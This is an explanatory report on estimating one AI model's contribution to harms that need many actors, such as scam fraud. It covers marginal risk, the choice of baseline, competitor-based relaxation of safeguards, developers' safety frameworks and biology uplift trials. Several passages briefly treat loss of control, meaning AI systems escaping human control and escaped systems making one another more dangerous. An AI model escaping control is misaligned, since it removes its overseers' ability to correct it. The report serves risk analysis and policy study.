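# Estimating how much one AI model contributes to harms that need many actors and steps

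## Harms with many contributors and the questions asked about them

Many of the harms people fear from artificial intelligence require more than an AI model. A large fraud, a cyberattack on a hospital or an attack with a pathogen takes several people, several tools and a series of steps, and a model supplies one piece or helps with a few. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators who assess the risk of such a model have to judge how much it contributes to a harm it could not cause alone. Some measures compare the world with the model to a world without it. Others come from game theory and divide the harm among its contributors. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with smoking and asbestos, estimate how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without an exposure. These measures can give very different numbers for the same model, mostly because people designed them to answer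 different questions.

Online fraud is a well-documented example of a harm that needs many actors and steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a crew, very likely in Cambodia, that used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to invent dating profiles and investment experts, write and translate messages to targets, and make images of forged documents. OpenAI thinks the crew may have dealt with hundreds of people but does not know how much money it took from them.

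Fraud takes more than messages, though. In *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Tom Robinson writes that a scam operator needs people to target, the means to reach and deceive them, and a way to move and launder their money. Criminals can buy all of this from specialists. The police organisation INTERPOL (2026) likewise finds that fraud networks increasingly work with dedicated money-laundering groups. Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, cites a United Nations estimate of scam losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

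### A fraud with four contributors

As a simplified example, suppose a fraud operation needs a criminal crew, a payment channel and a model to write the messages. Two models, A and B, write equally well, and the crew can get access to either. The harm is $100,000 if the crew, the channel and at least one model are available, and zero otherwise.

| Situation | Crew | Payment channel | Model A | Model B | Harm |
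|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100 |
| Without model A | yes | yes | no | yes | 100 |
| Without model B | yes | yes | yes | no | 100 |
| Without both models | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Without the crew | no | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Without the channel | yes | no | yes | yes | 0 |

There are sixteen possible combinations of the four contributors, and the ten that the table omits all have a harm of 0.

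The middle rows show that removing either model A or model B alone changes nothing, because the crew uses the other. If both are removed, the fraud cannot run. An assessor who examined each model separately and added up the results would wrongly conclude that AI contributes nothing to the fraud.

Two definitions pin this down. Write v(S) for the harm when the contributors in the set S are available, and N for the full set of four. The leave-one-out effect of a contributor is the harm with everyone available minus the harm when that one contributor is missing: v(N) − v(N without i). The joint effect of a group G is the harm that disappears when the whole group goes at once: v(N) − v(N without G). For the fraud:

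- leave-one-out effect of A: 100 − 100 = 0, and the same for B;
- leave-one-out effect of the crew: 100 − 0 = 100, and the same for the channel;
- joint effect of A and B: 100 − 0 = 100;
- joint effect of the crew and the channel: 100 − 0 = 100.

So removing contributors one at a time can understate or overstate their combined effect. The separate effects of the two models add up to 0, although their joint effect is 100. The separate effects of the crew and the channel add up to 200, twice the harm that could be prevented.

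The puzzle also arises when the models are unequal. Suppose B writes worse messages, so that a crew with only B does 90 units of harm, while a crew with A or with both does 100. The leave-one-out effect of A is 10 and that of B is still 0, but their joint effect is still 100.

Philosophers call this situation redundant causation. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, quote David Lewis's definition: two events are redundant causes of a third if all three occur, either of the two would have caused the third without the other, and the third would not have occurred if neither had. Gatto and Campbell wrote for epidemiologists, most of whom they suspected of underrating the problem. They warn that redundancy can make a true cause of disease appear not to be a cause.

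The same thing happens inside AI systems. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility for accidents among cooperating AI agents, describes a robot with two AI planners that each produce the same unsafe plan. Changing one planner while holding the other to its recorded behaviour doesn't prevent the accident, so a test that changes one component at a time gives both a score of zero. Changing both planners together does prevent it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that risks to society that look minor can combine and grow in ways that studying components in isolation misses.

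### Sufficient and component causes

It seems odd to say that model A is not a cause of the fraud when the crew may have written every message with it. Epidemiology has a model of causation that handles this better, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains it with a light switch. The light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, so flipping the switch does nothing if a storm has brought down the lines. People still tend to think of the switch as the cause because it is the last thing to move and the only part anyone normally has to touch.

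Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a complete causal mechanism: a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. "Minimal" means that the mechanism fails if any member of the set is missing. Each member is called a component cause, and the components need not act at the same time. In another of their examples, someone suffers a head injury that permanently disturbs their balance, and many years later falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The old injury and the ice are both components of one mechanism, as are the missing handrail and perhaps the person's shoes.

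The fraud has exactly two sufficient causes:

- crew, payment channel and model A;
- crew, payment channel and model B.

All four contributors together do not make a third mechanism, because one of them would be redundant. The crew and the channel belong to both mechanisms, so each is necessary for the harm. Model A belongs to only one and cannot complete it alone. The philosopher John Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, which Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, spells out as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Most causes of disease are like this, and so are most contributions of an AI model to a crime.

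Suzuki also distinguishes two kinds of analysis, which give different but true answers about model A's role in the fraud. Counterfactual analysis addresses "what if?", or what would have happened had a factor been different. In this case, removing A changes nothing. Sufficient-cause analysis starts from the outcome and addresses "why does it happen?" Here, A is a working part of one of the two mechanisms that can produce the fraud.

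Rothman and Greenland also point out that how strongly a component affects the frequency of an outcome depends on how common the other components it needs are, which matters for rating a model's danger. Imagine ten crews, each able to do 100 units of harm if it has both a message-writing model and a payment channel. No such model exists yet, and only two crews have a channel. Releasing model A adds 200 units of harm. The same release would add 1,000 if all ten crews had channels, and nothing if model B were already out. Model A is the same in all three cases, so tests of A alone can show how well it writes, but not how many crews have payment channels or whether B will already be out.

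### Substitutes and complements

In terms of sufficient causes, the crew and the channel are parts of the same mechanism, while A and B fill the same place in different mechanisms. A complement is a contribution that makes another more effective, or that the harm needs alongside it, so the crew, the channel and a model are complements. A and B are substitutes, meaning tools or people that can do the same job in the chain.

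Whether two products are substitutes or complements depends on the job as well as on the products. Two AI models can be substitutes for translating a message but complements in another task. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other models to turn into videos. A person can also substitute for a model. A recruit who writes German can do some of the work of a translation model, though more slowly. Koroleva reports that job advertisements linked to the scam industry have sought speakers of German, Polish, Italian and several other languages.

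How easily criminals can replace a lost part is an empirical question. The best illustration is still *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which traced each step of the business behind spam email. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites. A few companies hosted much of the infrastructure, but closing them might have done little, because thousands of other hosts existed and moving was cheap. Banks were harder to replace. Three handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Over another four months of purchases, many sellers changed banks, but almost always to another bank in the same small set.

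That makes the payment channel a good candidate for the part with no substitute, as in the table, though more recent events complicate this. Huione Guarantee, the largest marketplace for scam services, handled at least $31 billion before the messaging app Telegram banned its channels in May 2025. According to RUSI, its merchants were encouraged to move to Tudou Guarantee, a market in which Huione owned a large stake. Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, and a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee, then took the lead with about $35 million a day. An estimate that treated Huione as irreplaceable would have greatly overstated the effect of closing it.

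Yet Robinson also points out that all these marketplaces relied on the same two companies, Telegram for hosting and Tether for the digital currency in which customers paid. Criminals can replace one marketplace with another, but they may not have a ready substitute for Telegram or Tether. Whether criminals can do without a service therefore depends on how broadly the service is defined. The answer may likewise differ for model A alone and for message-writing models as a group.

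### Decision, apportionment and burden

When people ask how much an AI model contributes to a harm, they may have any of three questions in mind.

| Question | What it compares | Answer for the fraud | Measures built for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: what changes if a developer releases model A? | The world with A and the world without A | 0 if B is already out; 100 if no such model is | Marginal risk and uplift |
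| Apportionment: what share of the harm belongs to model A? | The contributors to a given harm with one another | Some part of the 100, depending on the rule | Shapley values |
| Burden: how much harm would vanish without this kind of tool? | The world with message-writing models and a world with none | 100 | Attributable fractions |

People ask the decision question when they can act on one model and have to take the rest of the world as it is. The natural measures for this question are marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a stated baseline, and uplift, which is the gain a person gets from having the model.

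Apportionment is more the concern of a court, insurer or regulator that has to divide responsibility for a harm. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this differs from the decision question. In the figures it uses, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for people exposed only to smoking, 0.67% for people exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for people exposed to both. If these differences are causal, removing smoking would reduce the risk for people exposed to both by about 85%, and removing asbestos would reduce it by about 79%. These percentages are valid estimates of the effect of removing each exposure, but they can't be used as shares of responsibility because they add up to 164%.

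Luo and colleagues instead sort the sick workers by what it would have taken to make them ill. Some needed both smoking and asbestos exposure, which makes the two complements. For others either one would have been enough, which makes them substitutes. The rule splits responsibility equally between the two exposures in both cases. On average across all types of worker, smoking bears 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos bears 45.57%, and background causes bear the rest.

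But removing asbestos would have saved a worker who needed both exposures to become ill, while doing nothing for a worker whom smoking alone would have made ill. The shares are 50% each in both cases, so a share of responsibility does not predict what a ban or a withdrawal would achieve.

Shapley values are the best-known way to divide a harm among its contributors so that the shares add up to the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to divide the modelled increase in cyber risk among the factors that make it up.

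The burden question is about a whole category of causes. Health authorities, for whom attributable fractions were developed, ask it about tobacco but rarely about one brand of cigarette. In the fraud example, message-writing models, the crew and the payment channel each account for a burden of 100% of the harm. Rothman and Greenland insist that this is not a mistake, since several causes can each be needed for the same case, and the sum of the fractions for different causes has no upper limit. The figures mislead only when someone reads them as shares, which would have to add up to 100%.

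Confusing decision with burden is the more serious mistake for AI policy. It may be true that model A adds nothing because model B is available, and that is a reason to think withholding A alone will not help, but it is not evidence that models like A and B are harmless. The reverse mistake is to learn that fraud of this kind would collapse without AI and conclude that withdrawing one model would be enough.

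Published figures are often not enough to answer any of the three questions. INTERPOL, for example, reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. To use this figure in a decision about one model, an assessor would have to know what the fraudsters would use if they didn't have that model. To estimate a burden, the assessor would need to know how much fraud the same crews would have committed with no AI at all. A comparison of profits also provides no rule for dividing the blame between the model, the crew and the people who launder the money.

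## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk measures what a model adds to the risk in a baseline, the world with which an assessor compares it. Absolute risk is the total risk of the harm, whoever and whatever contributes to it. In the notation of the fraud example, with S for everything available in the baseline, the marginal risk of model A is

v(S with A) − v(S).

A real assessment would use expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, but the subtraction is the same. A model's marginal risk depends on S, so readers can't interpret a figure published without its baseline.

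Assessors like marginal risk mainly because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves little evidence for calculating their probability. A comparison needs less evidence. An assessor who doesn't know how often fraud crews succeed can still conclude that model A adds no risk beyond model B's if the crews do equally well with both. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for AI systems that replace an existing process. The true outcomes of the old process may be unknowable or take years to appear, so comparing it with the AI system is more practical.

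Marginal risk also separates the risk AI adds from the risk that already existed, such as the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for existing harms like these that AI makes worse. It does not extend that recommendation to risks that AI creates, such as an AI system escaping human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It first estimates the risk without language models from historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control has no pre-AI history from which to estimate a baseline, and if the baseline risk is zero, marginal risk equals absolute risk.

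Marginal risk should still be expressed as an amount of harm, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. Fraud losses are also already large. On the United Nations' low estimate of $88.3 billion in scam losses, a 5% increase would cost victims another $4.4 billion a year.

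### The 2024 framework

Engineers used comparisons like this well before AI developers did. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. The current usage in AI comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. In the debate over these models, some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but neither point established how much danger the models added.

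Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for analysing a misuse. Applied to the fraud, they are:

1. Identify the threat: who the crews are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the existing risk, which here is the amount of fraud that crews commit without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, checks by banks and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
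5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, possibly with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps on defences are easy to skip, but they can change the estimate of marginal risk. If a filter catches a model's phishing emails as reliably as it catches human ones, even thousands of them add little harm. In other cases the volume itself is the problem. Kapoor and colleagues worry, for example, that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate such material.

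When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found no evidence of marginal risk in four of them, those on spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the target), cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity. They added that this did not make the studies wrong. A study that never measured the baseline can show neither that a model adds risk nor that it is harmless. The models in those studies are now long out of date, but the gap in method seems to remain. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

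### Four possible baselines

Kapoor and colleagues mostly had the status quo in mind as the baseline, but they allowed others, including hypothetical ones. For instance, an assessor could compare an open release with a closed one, as long as they also examined how well the closed model's safeguards work. Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use or under discussion for advanced AI: human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

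Adding some detail to the fraud example shows how far apart these can be. So far we have assumed that the crew is helpless without a model, which is unrealistic because people wrote scam letters for centuries before models existed. Suppose instead that the crew does 30 units of harm with hired writers, 50 with the best model of 2023, 80 with the predecessor of model A, and, as before, 100 with A or B.

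| Baseline | What the crew has instead of A | Harm in the baseline | Marginal risk of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Hired writers | 30 | 70 |
| A fixed past date | The best model of 2023 | 50 | 50 |
| The developer's previous model | The predecessor of A | 80 | 20 |
| A competitor's model | Model B | 100 | 0 |

The harm with model A is 100 in every row, and only the comparison changes.

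Human performance is a natural baseline for single tasks, but showing that a model writes better messages than a person does not measure harm. A fixed date lets assessors compare this year's model with next year's on the same scale, but the world it describes becomes more hypothetical every year. The developer's previous model is the easiest comparison to run, because the developer has both models, but it can be badly misleading. If B is already out, the figure of 20 overstates what A adds, and if the previous model was dangerous, the same figure makes A look less dangerous than it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns in particular against approving an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's last one.

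Comparing a new model with a competitor's comes closest to the choice a developer faces, but a competitor's model is also the hardest baseline to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether this baseline includes the company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors, and whether it includes systems that competitors are expected to release soon. If it includes expected releases, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

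*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use all four kinds of baseline, which makes their published results hard to compare.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reduce the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk.

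In the original version of the fraud, where the crew can do nothing without a model, the two calculations for model A are:

- pre-AI: v(crew, channel, A) − v(crew, channel) = 100 − 0 = 100;
- post-AI, with B already out: v(crew, channel, A, B) − v(crew, channel, B) = 100 − 100 = 0.

If the crew can hire writers who do 30 units of harm, the pre-AI figure falls to 70 but the post-AI figure stays at 0.

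Both figures are valid, but they apply to different questions. The post-AI figure is the relevant one for the decision question. The pre-AI figure measures how much harm a crew can do with A that it could not do before such models existed, which is closer to the burden question. A developer that publishes either figure simply as "marginal risk" can mislead readers, because the same model can add no risk against the post-AI baseline and account for the whole fraud against the pre-AI one.

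The post-AI figure also depends on which model is released first. If A had been released a week before B, A's marginal risk would have been 100 and B's would have been 0, even though the models themselves would be the same. A developer that waits for a competitor to release a dangerous model therefore gets a better score than one that releases first, even if both are equally careful.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about the type of baseline. They recommend that developers state which type they use, and they warn that under post-AI baselines every model can look safe while the total risk climbs. Reporting marginal risk against both types would be better still. A developer that has tested a model against one baseline has done half the work for the other, and a wide gap between the two results shows that the model's low score depends on other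 models being available.

### The argument for a competitor baseline

Suppose model A has safeguards that make it refuse to write scam messages, and B has none. The developer of A wonders whether its safeguards are worth their cost, since they annoy honest users and take time to build. The argument for relaxing them goes like this:

1. A model as capable as A is already available.
2. Its safeguards are weaker than A's.
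3. People whom A's safeguards stop can use the other model and do the same harm.
4. So relaxing A's safeguards would add little or no harm.

People usually state only the first two premises and the conclusion, but the argument depends mostly on the third premise. It amounts to the claim that A and B are full substitutes for everyone who might misuse them. If they are, the conclusion follows, because the safeguard would stop nobody.

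Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive. They say that before relying on it, a company would have to show that the other model has passed the relevant threshold of dangerous capability and lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The capability comparison is hard because developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which may come from different tests or make the model look better than it is. The dangerous errors here are overrating the competitor's model and underrating one's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 treats any one-time test of a model's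 abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it. By that standard, A may be able to do more than B even if they score the same on a test.

Safeguards are harder still to compare from outside. A company may keep some of them secret, others don't show in the model's answers, and two companies can get the same protection by different methods. A company making the comparison also has a commercial interest in the result, and Williams and colleagues add that companies may be biased towards thinking well of their own safety measures and badly of others'.

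### When a substitute cancels a model's contribution

Even a perfect comparison of the two models would not establish the third premise. For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold. Bad actors must know about the competitor's risky model and be able to switch to it easily. The two models must also have no complementarities, meaning that using both gives a criminal no advantage over using one.

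Suppose ten crews each have a payment channel, and each can do 100 units of harm with a model that will write for it. Model A refuses to write for them, but model B is available without safeguards. If all ten crews use B, the harm is already 1,000 units, and relaxing A's safeguards adds none. Now suppose three crews have never heard of B, and two others know of it but lack the computers to run it. Only the other five crews use B, and the harm is 500 units. Suppose also that a crew using both models does 130 units of harm, perhaps because A is better at German and B at forging documents.

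If A's developer now relaxes its safeguards, the three uninformed crews start using A and add 300 units. The two that could not run B add 200. The five that already had B combine it with A and add 30 each, or 150 in all. The total rises from 500 to 1,150, although both premises about the models were true and the simple argument implied no change.

Williams and colleagues question whether the awareness condition holds, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public and a criminal may just use the best-known product. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, with exceptions such as moving from a hosted model to an open one that the user has to run. They think the condition that there are no complementarities is unlikely to hold. These are judgements, not measurements, but the last one fits the influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently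 for other companies' video models. Whether the conditions hold also depends on the criminals. A well-organised scam company that tries every new tool will find B within days, but a lone amateur may not.

The substitute also has to stay available. If B is a hosted service and its owner withdraws it after A's developer has relaxed A's safeguards, A becomes the only model that will write for the crews, and its marginal risk rises from near zero to nearly the whole harm. An open-weight B is a more dependable substitute because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, its developer can't recall the copies. An open release therefore becomes a permanent part of the post-AI baseline for every other model.

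### Accidents and loss of control

The argument is weaker for accidents, because the people harmed are not looking for a substitute. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice, assistance with suicide and what the press has called "AI psychosis". Dangerous medical advice from model A is no less harmful because model B gives it too. The number of such cases depends on how many people use each model and how often it responds harmfully.

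Suppose B has 20 million users and seriously harms 5 in every million, or 100 people. A has 10 million users and better safeguards, and seriously harms 1 in every million, or 10 people. If A's developer lowers its safeguards to B's level, A harms 50 people, and the total rises by 40, from 110 to 150, while B's record stays as bad as it was.

The developer is deciding about A's safeguards, so the baseline is A with its safeguards on, which has 110 victims. Under the competitor baseline, if A's users would otherwise have used B, a world without A would also have 150 victims, and A with weak safeguards would add none. That arithmetic is correct, but it is relevant to deciding whether A should exist.

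With loss of control, a second risky model may add as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues suppose that one model carries a 1% chance of such an event and note that two could double it. (If the chances are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%.) They add that several escaped systems might make each other more dangerous, in which case the total risk would exceed the sum of the separate risks. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes a similar argument, using the example of a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second careless laboratory nearby would not make the first any safer.

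The analogy is good for accidents and loss of control but much weaker for misuse, because a criminal with one adequate tool may not need a second. So the blog post goes too far in dismissing marginal risk altogether. Marginal risk also gives the right answer for the laboratory, as long as the person calculating it doesn't assume that a similar risk nearby must cancel the laboratory's own. Against a baseline that includes the other laboratory, the first still adds almost a full percentage point a month.

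Also, if a developer may relax its safeguards whenever a competitor has weaker ones, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it take less care because a rival has had more crashes.

### What developers and the EU have adopted

In October 2025 GovAI counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite one of its own.

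Some companies decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools available at a fixed date. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon if it had only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and it compares those models with the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out between those two dates, so only Anthropic's baseline includes chatbots. Because both dates are fixed, a competitor's new release can't make a model look less dangerous.

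Meta's February 2025 framework uses a very different test. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under this leave-one-out test, two interchangeable models like A and B would both stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, likewise includes already available open-weight models in its baseline.

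Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Before making the change, OpenAI must judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. That last requirement keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it would permit very weak safeguards if the competitor had none. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it declared in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after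 the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that OpenAI had already started on a new version.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, permits lower security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The company argues that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped a broader sentence from the previous version, which had made the company's adoption of the protocols depend on what others did. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked version 3.0 down on its definition of acceptable risk, because the framework lets the company justify deployments by their marginal risk relative to competitors.

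Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

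In exchange, Anthropic accepted duties that a baseline based only on competitors would not impose. In its regular risk reports, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own share is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. Where the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. If all the other frontier developers can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay its own models until it does.

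In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI gives the new policy a mixed review. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but fears that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff anticipated disappointment and pointed out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones.

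A competitor baseline does not oblige a company to keep releasing models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A model ahead of all others has no full substitute, so its marginal risk can be high even against a post-AI baseline.

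European rules do not fully settle when a company may use other available models as its baseline. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, separates security measures, such as protection against the theft of a model, from safety measures, which concern the model's behaviour and use. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing a company to take account of comparable open models when it decides how much security its own model needs. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning to weaken its safety measures, where accidents increase with the number of users and a competitor's poor safety measures do not make anyone safer.

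## What uplift experiments measure

An assessor can measure uplift directly by giving a model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing how the two groups do, as in a drug trial. Real attacks are out of the question, so the participants do a proxy task, which is safer but calls on some of the same skills. For the fraud, researchers might have people write scam messages to volunteers who have agreed to play the victims.

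Researchers should randomly assign which participants get the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled or more eager might pick it, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of skill or eagerness. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance apart from access to the model, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

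Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers can state the uplift in two ways:

- as a difference, p₁ − p₀;
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀.

If success rises from 10% to 15%, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the difference is 0.4 percentage points but the ratio is 5. A large relative rise from a low rate may therefore add few successes.

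The control group works without the model and provides the baseline, so the baseline depends on what the researchers let that group use. In most of the trials below, the control group has today's internet without AI. This is a kind of pre-AI baseline, though no such internet has ever existed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks represented the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used non-pathogenic materials and gave participants goals but no instructions.

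The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The internet group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

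The control group represented novices who have the ordinary internet of 2025 but no AI and nobody to ask. The AI group had models from three companies at once, so the trial estimated their joint effect on the tasks. It can't show what would happen if only one company withdrew its model.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference is more informative. Calculated from the same counts by a standard method, it runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had designed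 the trial to detect.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but excluding the other participants partly undoes the random assignment. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

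Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They concluded that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase their success at complex laboratory work.

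### A study of tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. Novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control condition was again web search without AI.

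The study had two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They switched between working with and without AI from task to task, so each person served as their own control, but the researchers fixed the order instead of randomizing it. The other 47 people had a scientific or technical background and could program. They usually did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

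Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 12 points, or a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates.

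The average effect also hides a lot of variation between tasks:

| Task | Mean score without AI | Mean score with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Questions about work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
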